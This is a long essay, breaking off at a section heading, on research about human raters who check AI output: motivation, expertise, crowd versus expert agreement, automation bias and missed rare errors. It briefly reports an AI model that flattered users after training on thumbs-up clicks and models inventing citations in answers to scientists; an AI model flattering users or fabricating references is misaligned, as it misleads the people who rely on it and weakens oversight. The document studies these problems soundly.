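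In the meta-analysis, intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting its quantity. This is encouraging for oversight, where a careless verdict can do harm. It is also somewhat surprising, because a worthy purpose and curiosity mostly increased quantity in the crowdsourcing experiments. One reason may be that the researchers in those experiments tried to create motivation on the spot, whereas much of the motivation in the meta-analysis was probably there already, and people who already enjoy a task have often practised it.

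The correlations may also arise partly because good performance leads to enjoyment, as Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so a rater who often catches errors may come to like looking for them. Raters' reported enjoyment of the work would then predict their accuracy even if enjoyment had no effect on it.

Intrinsic motivation mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this to crowding out, but the same pattern could appear even if motivation stayed the same. In the previous section's worked example, the accuracy gap between the rater who cared most about being right and the one who cared least was 40 percentage points without a bonus and 25 points with a 25-cent bonus. Selecting interested raters should therefore help most where a developer can't measure accuracy well enough to pay for it.

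### Should AI data come from people who enjoy producing it?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that developers should build data collection around intrinsic motivation, with payments as an occasional nudge. They think paid platforms create a vicious circle. Splitting work into tiny repetitive pieces makes it boring, so platforms offer more money and tighten control, which makes people care even less and look for shortcuts. Asking a chatbot to do the task is now the easiest shortcut. As alternatives, they point to games and to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write a great deal without pay.

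Some of the evidence that rewards can crowd out interest comes from a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who expected a reward for drawing later spent less of their free time on it, and their pictures got slightly lower ratings than those of children who expected nothing. The research on crowding out, including this experiment, matters more for a site that depends on volunteers coming back than for raters whose pay continues.

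A more serious difficulty is that Santy and colleagues define good data mainly by how natural it is, meaning that it shows how people behave when nobody is steering them with artificial rewards or constraints. This definition suits a developer who wants a model to learn how people talk, but not one who wants to know whether an answer is correct, since people can make mistakes naturally. Finding errors often means reading things that nobody would choose to read, and a reviewer who works only on interesting cases will leave the boring ones unchecked.

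Wikipedia is also the result of a long process of selection. Wallace and colleagues note that the site relies on a small number of editors for each topic and has trouble keeping enough of them. A developer who needs 10,000 checked answers about tax forms by next month can't count on finding enough volunteers interested in tax.

Santy and colleagues' argument is strongest when it concerns raters' use of chatbots. As they point out, people rarely feel they need shortcuts in a hobby they care about. If interested raters are less likely to let another model judge for them, they could have a larger advantage now than the older experiments suggest. Most of the experiments above can't test this, because their workers had no capable chatbot to consult.

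### Unpaid votes on chatbot answers

Unpaid people already judge chatbots in very large numbers. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

Voters on Chatbot Arena choose their own questions, so they probably have at least some interest in the answers. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it harder for them to notice a mistake. Little is known about who the voters are. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. People with that interest in chatbots may not be interested in medicine or law.

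The same researchers compared some of the votes with experts' judgements. Voters agreed with individual experts 72% to 83% of the time, not far below the 79% to 90% of the time that two experts agreed with each other. However, these voters were comparing a leading model of the time with much weaker ones, so the better answer may have been fairly obvious.

Voters also respond to things that have little to do with accuracy. A 2024 analysis by the site's team found that longer answers tended to win, and that length mattered much more than headings, bold type or lists. Longer answers may sometimes be more complete. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and found that people preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims, which is harder to justify.

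Developers can exploit these preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in the rankings, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score through luck alone, and it also favours variants that suit the voters' tastes.

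Votes can cause more direct harm when developers train on them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting this behaviour. Users clicked only because they liked or disliked an answer, and many apparently liked being told they were right.

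## Does knowing the subject help raters find errors in model output?

The users who encouraged GPT-4o's flattery could tell whether they liked an answer, but not always whether it was true, which often takes knowledge of the subject. If interested raters catch more errors mainly because they know more, developers could test raters' knowledge and ignore their interest. The studies that compare experts with other raters did not measure interest, so they can't show whether knowledge is the main reason. They do show how much knowledge can help, and that raters need more than knowledge of the subject.

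### How scientists check answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten expert raters, all scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each scientist chose three papers they had written, asked an AI system twelve questions about them, and thought aloud while reading the answers for the first time.

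Several scientists designed their questions as tests. One wrote a question with an easy part and a very hard part, and another asked misleading questions to see whether the system would accept their premises. All ten checked answers against the papers and demanded accuracy in numbers, tables and equations.

Because they knew the subject, the scientists caught errors that sounded convincing, including conceptual ones that lay raters tend to miss. The system listed reflection, refraction and absorption among the processes by which a diffractive optic works, and one scientist objected that it works by diffraction, which is a different process. Another asked how a crash-safety system helps in normal operation, and noticed that the answer ignored that a crash is not normal operation.

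People who know the technology seem to notice different faults from people who know the subject. In an earlier phase, two scientists and the system's developer labelled the faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 labels, 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists, and 14 only by the developer. In an answer about tests of a microphone array, for example, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also saw a mistake about the order of the tests. Some of the difference may be in wording, since everyone made up their own labels.

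Even the ten scientists overlooked errors they weren't expecting. Only one set out to check that the citations were correct. Others found false ones by chance, including one who saw mistakes in their own name. Everyone then worked through a 34-question checklist based on the faults from the earlier phase. Martin-Boyle and colleagues count eight scientists who found invented citation details at this stage, although they name only five. No group reread the answers without the checklist, so a second look alone might have turned up some of these details. The scientists also found the checklist tiring.

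The scientists took part without pay, and the answers were about their own work. They presumably had interest, knowledge and a stake, yet nearly all failed to check the citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest this was because the scientists didn't know how often models invent references, and because checking takes time. Telling raters where models tend to go wrong might help even those who know and care about the subject.

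The study has no comparison group of outsiders, and it counted how many scientists noticed each kind of fault, not how many faults they missed. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that is now old, so a current system would probably make different mistakes.

### Experts and crowds on the same items

SummEval, a 2021 dataset of 1,600 news summaries by 16 AI systems, allows a more direct comparison. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five Mechanical Turk workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (the sentences build on each other), consistency (the article supports every claim), fluency (the sentences are well formed) and relevance (the summary keeps the important content).

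Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two AI judges score the same summaries. The judges were Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, in versions with about 27 billion parameters. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The table shows agreement with the experts as α, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value means two sources disagree more than they would by chance. Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two, and compared the AI judges and the crowd's median with the median of all three experts.

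| Criterion | Another expert | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

Both AI judges agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did on everything except fluency. On relevance, they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, although the median of three people's ratings is a more stable benchmark than the median of two.

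The crowd workers seem to have formed one overall impression of each summary. Their most common score was 4 on every criterion, and a summary they scored highly on one criterion usually scored well on the others. The average α between pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. A worker who rates by overall impression could give a well-written summary a high score for consistency even if it contained an invented fact.

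Agreement within each group would have been a poor way to find the better raters. By a slightly different version of α, agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts on their first attempt. The experts reached 0.71 after a second round to correct their ratings, so some of their advantage over the crowd may come from this extra round. They may also have been more careful. Their expertise was in summarisation, not in the subjects of the articles, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of knowing the task than for the value of knowing the subject.

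The fluency results show why low agreement doesn't always mean poor judgement. The experts' median score was 5, the maximum, for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' score only 13% of the time and Qwen 25%, usually because the models scored lower. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would have matched the experts 86% of the time without finding any bad sentences.

Despite their low scores, both judges' rankings of the summaries correlated modestly with the experts' (0.25 and 0.30). Much of their disagreement was therefore about strictness, or in signal detection terms, criterion and not sensitivity. The summaries were entirely in lower case, and one cause may be that the judges took the instruction to look for capitalisation errors more literally than the experts did. The crowd's scores for fluency and consistency were also more spread out than the experts', so a different use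 of the scale may explain part of the crowd's negative agreement too.

Haldar and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from the AI judges' internal activity. In seven of eight cases, these predictions agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. For fluency, agreement rose to 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The judges' internal activity evidently contained more information about summary quality than their scores did.

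Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also found that AI models matched trained coders better than crowd workers did. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, classified 100 texts for each of 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning. Thirteen AI models and 165 workers from the survey platform CloudResearch Connect followed the same instructions. Each worker classified 20 texts.

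On the seven tasks where the coders agreed with each other most, their average α was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average α fell to 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did on both sets of tasks. However, the coders had prepared the instructions, which may have given them a shared understanding that the workers lacked. The coders were also not specialists in all 14 topics.

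An AI judge can also match a crowd's average opinion more closely than a typical member does. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 Prolific workers and OpenAI's o3 model checked 900 chatbot replies for problems such as leaving a user's false belief uncorrected. Agreement (α) was 0.58 between o3 and the workers' average score, compared with 0.32 between an individual worker and the average of the others.

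This doesn't show that o3 was right, since it could share the crowd's biases. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3. They suggest the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers had designed the scoring rules, so they may have been inclined to agree with a judge that applied those rules strictly.

If an AI model's judgements are as good as an untrained crowd's, a developer's main reasons to pay people are to get knowledge the model lacks, to catch errors that both the model and the system under review would make, and to find out what a community thinks.

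### Can raters say whether they are experts?

Asking people about their expertise is easier than testing it, but the answers may be of very little use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people each classify uses of the word "they" in 48 Reddit comments as referring to several people, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. Hartmann compared their answers with a standard that a second linguist had largely agreed with.

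| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who said they had skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other Prolific workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The workers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann thinks many of them didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics. They may have claimed expertise honestly but lacked the relevant knowledge, because someone can write excellent English without ever having analysed a pronoun.

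The local students got about six more comments right than the self-described experts, even though English was not their first language. With only seven students, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Students with good grades may also be unusually diligent, and two of the seven had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The study gives strong reason to distrust self-described expertise on Prolific, but only weak evidence that good grades are a better way to choose raters.

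The best AI model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. One local student was right 95.7% of the time, and the best AI model scored 89.9% on the comments that this student classified. The student's score was the highest of 73 people's and was probably partly due to luck, but it suggests that a very good human rater could still compete with the best models on this task.

Some of the "wrong" answers revealed a fault in the instructions. Hartmann had told raters to label "everyone" as plural, but had also described statements about all members of a group as generic. Many people followed the second rule and chose "generic", while the AI models tended to follow the first. Hartmann later revised the categories. Accepting "generic" for the three affected comments would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point in a group of the better raters. But a developer who scores raters on gold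 items would count this reasoning as an error unless someone read the raters' own comments.

### Practice with models and with the work

People can also learn to judge AI output by using AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked raters whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Those who often used language models for writing were very good at this without special training or feedback, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. They outperformed most automatic detectors, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or made it sound more human.

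The accuracy of a majority vote overstates the accuracy of its members, but these five must have been accurate individually too. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would need to be right about 93% of the time for the majority to be wrong only once in 300. If they tended to make the same mistakes, each would need to be more accurate than that.

Frequent users relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features of the writing. They were using knowledge of how models write, not of the articles' subjects, and the NASA scientists lacked similar knowledge when they trusted the citations. But recognising AI text doesn't mean finding errors in it, because an article can be obviously AI-written and entirely accurate. Frequent users may also have been more interested in writing to begin with, or better at it.

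Doing a job may help people see differences between models that benchmarks miss. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it sets for its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

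Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, and that neither met the standard for employees.

The tasks also differed from those in the benchmarks, so the graders' knowledge may not explain the gap between the models. With only 11 tasks, one model getting full marks on two tasks where the other got nothing would be enough to create a gap of about 18 points.

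### When experts disagree

Even if experts don't favour work in their own field, a developer still has to decide which experts to believe. The NASA scientists disagreed about what makes a good answer. Some wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount verbose. Some liked the system admitting uncertainty, which frustrated others.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the coders' α ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Some of the low values are misleading because disagreements lower α sharply when a category is rare. On a task about commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts on average, but α was only 0.37 because they would have agreed on about 84% by chance.

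The AI models had trouble with the same texts as the coders. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models agreed with one coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two were split. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or instructions were ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with a human label isn't necessarily wrong. However, texts with one right answer that many readers miss could produce the same pattern.

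Better instructions can remove some of the disagreement. In one task, coders judged whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers wrote clearer definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases, the coders' agreement (α) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They were classifying the same texts a second time, so familiarity may have helped, but most of the recent AI models also agreed with them more under the new instructions.

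Writing down how an individual expert judges may be harder. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had rated business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. A version that used information about the expert's professional background gave exactly the same rating as the expert 20% to 39% of the time. Adding the expert's own description of their criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine, though for six of them the drop was less than five percentage points.

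The experts described their criteria after rating the proposals, so they may have been rationalising instinctive decisions. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, two of the smallest models did worse with more detailed instructions. But when Lin and colleagues put a few of an expert's actual ratings in the prompt, the model matched all nine experts better than it did with no examples. New human raters might also learn more from an expert's past ratings than from the expert's stated criteria, though the study didn't test this.

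## Which raters notice when an AI's suggestion is wrong?

Many raters now start with a label or answer that an AI system proposes, which they accept or change. This saves time, but a rater who would have found the right answer alone may accept a wrong one. Researchers have studied this by planting wrong suggestions and comparing the raters who caught them with those who didn't.

### People who like AI miss more of its errors

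In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the claim was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control which ones were wrong, but copied the kinds of mistakes language models had made with similar tables.

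The researchers varied three things at random, creating eight groups. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could also win a 75 pence bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

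Some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. The more they liked AI, the more wrong suggestions they accepted and the less accurate they were. The sceptics caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The differences in accuracy and misses remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

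However, sceptics may not have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so anyone who was quick to object had an advantage. For example, a sceptic who rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones would have almost the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.2) as an enthusiast who rejects 65% and 20%. On a batch like this one, the sceptic would score 73% and the enthusiast 71%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would score 70% and the enthusiast 79%. A developer who hired sceptics because of this experiment would probably get raters who miss fewer wrong suggestions, but not necessarily raters with better judgement.

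The researchers also measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. Only 1,230 of the participants, or 44%, had taken the attitude survey. The rest were recruited later because too few of those surveyed came back, and they performed about as well as the participants who liked AI. Beck and colleagues point out that these later recruits are the raters a developer would normally get.

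Liking AI, being interested in AI and being interested in emissions are also different things, but people who are fascinated by AI probably tend to think well of it. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who are likely to be more positive about AI than most people, may miss errors when they check their own systems. If so, an interest in the technology could make someone a worse overseer, even if an interest in the subject would help.

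Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make Beck and colleagues' participants more careful with the other seven. This is surprising, because people react to an AI's mistakes in other ways. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. But these people were told how often the tool had failed, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to notice the errors themselves. People may also trust a tool less without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

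### Why money and time made little difference

The bonus had no effect on accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that it was worth very little. A typical rater had a one in ten chance of winning 75 pence, so the bonus had an expected value of 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. If trying harder raised that chance to 15%, the rater would earn less than 4 pence extra on average. The bonus experiments described earlier also suggest that small or hard-to-win bonuses do little.

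Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers expressing intrinsic motivation, and many spent longer on each screen than expected. However, the researchers did not measure motivation, and participants who write to researchers are probably more motivated than most.

The raw correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero (below 0.04). But when the researchers divided people into four groups by total time and adjusted for their other characteristics, slower people were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. The two results may differ because a few people left a page open while they did something else. Such extreme times can hide a correlation but have little effect on which group a person falls into. People spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right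 ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a developer could not have used hesitation to tell which suggestions to recheck.

The kind of error mattered far more than the bonus.

| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or the wrong scope | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

These percentages come from only a handful of tables, so the gaps could differ with other reports. But a gap of about 50 points between spelling errors and conceptual ones is hard to attribute to the choice of tables alone. Anyone can catch a spelling error by comparing the digits, whereas catching a conceptual error requires understanding what should count as a company's emissions. The rules for this were at the bottom of every screen, but most participants still did not apply them correctly.

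The AI's suggestion for one table, from the phone company BlackBerry, was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either the average for the local grid or the particular contracts they have signed, and people who did not know this saw a mistake where there was none. Not knowing the subject can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses, and extra time may make false alarms more common by giving people longer to find imaginary faults.

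Requiring people to type in the correct figure made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy was 68% when a correction was required and 66% when it was not, a statistically significant difference, but it did not change in the regression, which adjusted for participants' characteristics. Neither result supports the paper's claim that required corrections made people less engaged. People may have set a higher threshold for objecting because it took more effort. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of raters could flag errors and another could fix them, so that nobody saves work by accepting a suggestion.

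### Do thoughtful people rely on AI less?

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, seems likely to protect against accepting wrong suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. For each pictured meal, workers picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

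People with no AI picked the right ingredient to remove from those meals 49% of the time. People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation did so only 8% of the time, so the suggestion made most of the people who could have found the answer miss it.

The researchers also tried three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think before they see or accept a suggestion. Some people had to decide for themselves first and could then revise their answer. Some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how people with high and low need for cognition did on the meals where the AI was wrong.

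| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient removed, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Best replacement also chosen, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Best replacement also chosen, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

Without forcing, people who enjoy thinking (those high in need for cognition) did no better than others when the AI was wrong. They copied its whole wrong answer more often, 39% of the time compared with 22% for people low in need for cognition, who usually made some other mistake instead. Across all the meals, they got 66% of ingredients right, compared with 45% for the low group. This lead must have come entirely from the meals where the AI was right. They may have been better at understanding and following the AI's advice, which is a useful skill but different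 from oversight.

Forcing may help people with high need for cognition more, as Buçinca and colleagues conclude, but the evidence is uncertain. For the full answer, the improvement was 9 points in the high group and 3 in the low group, but the paper's standard errors imply that a gap this size could easily be due to chance. For the choice of ingredient, forcing helped both groups by similar amounts. The questionnaire measuring need for cognition also had only four questions, so it may have put many people in the wrong group.

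The experiment gives another reason not to treat enjoyment as a sign of good oversight. On meals where the system's suggestions were wrong, people did worse the more they said they would like to use the system, while those who found the task difficult were better at spotting the right ingredient. A developer who chooses an interface based on how much raters like it might therefore pick the least helpful one.

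People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and change one's mind, were less accurate at judging whether an AI's plans were flawed in an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). The 214 participants reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw. Participants counted as accurate if their written feedback identified the flaw, or if they did not report one when the plan was sound. Each extra point on the six-point open-mindedness scale was associated with 28% lower odds of being accurate (an odds ratio of 0.72), equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance of being accurate to about 42%.

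The result that more open-minded people were worse at finding flaws is surprising and may be backwards. Participants who had to identify an assumption behind the AI's plan before giving feedback were the most accurate group in the raw data, but they come last in the statistical model that produced the odds ratio. Accuracy on the flawed plans is also higher in the model but lower in the raw data. Parts of the paper's appendix describe the results as if the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If it did, each additional point of open-mindedness would be associated with 39% higher odds of being accurate, and the small, non-significant positive association with need for cognition would become negative. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the study is not good evidence about either trait.

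### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Raters might do better with more time and internet access. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, the freelancers gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

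After hours of research, the freelancers were right on about 74% of the questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Half of them also received research questions that the model wrote to help them check its answers, but these did not improve their overall accuracy. The freelancers became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

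Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion too. But web searches may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare these freelancers with a large, randomly chosen group who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers.

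Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked without AI, though not at random. Their average accuracy was 73%, almost the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people this could be luck, but seeing the same answers may also have pulled the other raters towards the model's accuracy, which would help weak raters and hold back strong ones. A developer who has found unusually good raters may get more from them by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own.

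Paying for correct answers did not clearly solve the problem. The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 for each question whether or not they were right. The other 39 could earn another $15 for every correct answer, a very large bonus for rating work. This second group also became more confident in wrong answers after their research. Among people who did not receive the research questions, average accuracy was 74% with or without the bonus. However, the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. They introduced it for the second batch of people along with other changes, such as letting them stop researching once they reached a conclusion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

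An earlier experiment in the same paper did randomise an incentive. Its 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 about similar topics, and half of them knew they could earn a £6 bonus. This made no significant difference to their accuracy. But participants could earn the bonus only by questioning the model so well that an AI imitating their approach became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody managed this. Because the bonus did not depend on participants' own answers, the result is little evidence of what a bonus for correct answers would do.

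Showing people both sides was more promising. Half of the 192 participants read arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers before questioning the model. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better when the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, a developer could help raters consider the alternative without having to find people who do so naturally.

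Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked people recruited through Prolific to answer questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

The improvement was 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, though suggestions may still have helped when the model was wrong. People tended to fix on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where people used them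 as a shortcut instead of checking. Interest might reduce this harm if it makes a task less tedious, but Xu and colleagues did not measure interest.

The participants were not specialists, but many of the questions needed specialist knowledge. On the wider set of questions, including those where the model was more confident, unaided people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases. A lay rater who rejected the model's answers more often would therefore have had many more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

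### Why people miss rare errors

In each of these experiments, at least a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. A good model may be wrong much less often, which makes each error harder to catch. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, as a simple version of screening luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

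Part of the explanation is that objecting to rare errors seldom pays. In the signal detection model, a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the threshold at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. The rarer errors are, the more evidence the rater should demand before objecting. The table shows what happens to a rater with a d′ of 1.5 who follows this rule.

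| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | 24% | 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 3% | less than 0.1% | 98% |

The rater in the last row gives 98% correct verdicts but is almost useless, because accepting every output without reading it would be just as accurate. Real people don't adjust their threshold this far. But a developer who pays for overall accuracy when errors are rare rewards raters for not objecting. If one miss does as much harm as nine false alarms, the developer should want a rater facing 10% errors to use the same threshold as one facing 50%, and should set pay to encourage that.

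Skill also matters more when errors are rare. If the rater's d′ rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the share of errors caught would rise from 77% to 89% when half of the outputs were wrong, and from 24% to 64% when a tenth were wrong. If interest improves raters' sensitivity by leading them to learn a subject, experiments with many planted errors could understate the value of interest.

Asking people to be careful may not be enough. In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that the extra misses came from a shift in threshold, not a loss of sensitivity, and that several attempts to correct the threshold failed. Short bursts of practice did help people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. In these bursts, people saw many targets in a row and learned after each image whether they had been right. Developers could do the same by occasionally giving raters a batch of gold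 items with many planted errors and immediate feedback.

### Does interest keep people alert?

Attention also fades during a long session. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who spent only about nine minutes on the ten tables, may not have worked long enough for fatigue to show. A rater who only slightly minds typing in a correction on the first table may accept a wrong figure on the hundredth to avoid typing another.

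Rewards can slow this decline, depending on how they are structured. In 2016, Esterman and colleagues gave people a dull ten-minute attention test in which they could keep up to $18. When each error cost a small amount, performance declined as usual. When a mistake on one particular target near the end could cost them the whole sum, performance declined less. The researchers argue that small losses leave less and less at stake as the session goes on, whereas a large loss remains possible until the end. Gold items could have a similar effect if raters knew that an important one might come at any time. But ten minutes is much shorter than a shift, and the test required quick reactions, not careful reading.

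There is even less evidence about interest. The experiments on interest and effort described earlier measured persistence, not accuracy. Working with AI may also reduce people's initial interest. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance but left them more bored and less intrinsically motivated when they went back to working alone.

Even raters with a lasting interest in a subject may get bored after hours of checking answers about it. Someone who loves astronomy might enjoy the first twenty answers about planets, but if the answers are all correct and say much the same thing, the next two hundred will probably be boring.

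## Do specialists judge work in their own field fairly?

People with a lasting interest in a subject often make a career of it, which gives them a stake in how others judge work in their field. Grant review is a good place to see the effects because scientists decide which of their colleagues' projects deserve money, and the resulting research gives some indication of whether they chose well. The main studies did not measure interest separately from knowledge, so they are about specialists, most of whom presumably have both.

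The best-known of these studies, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. It concludes that reviewers know more about the quality of projects in their own area but are also more biased about them. An earlier full draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method in detail, though later versions revised its estimates.

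### How to tell knowledge from favouritism

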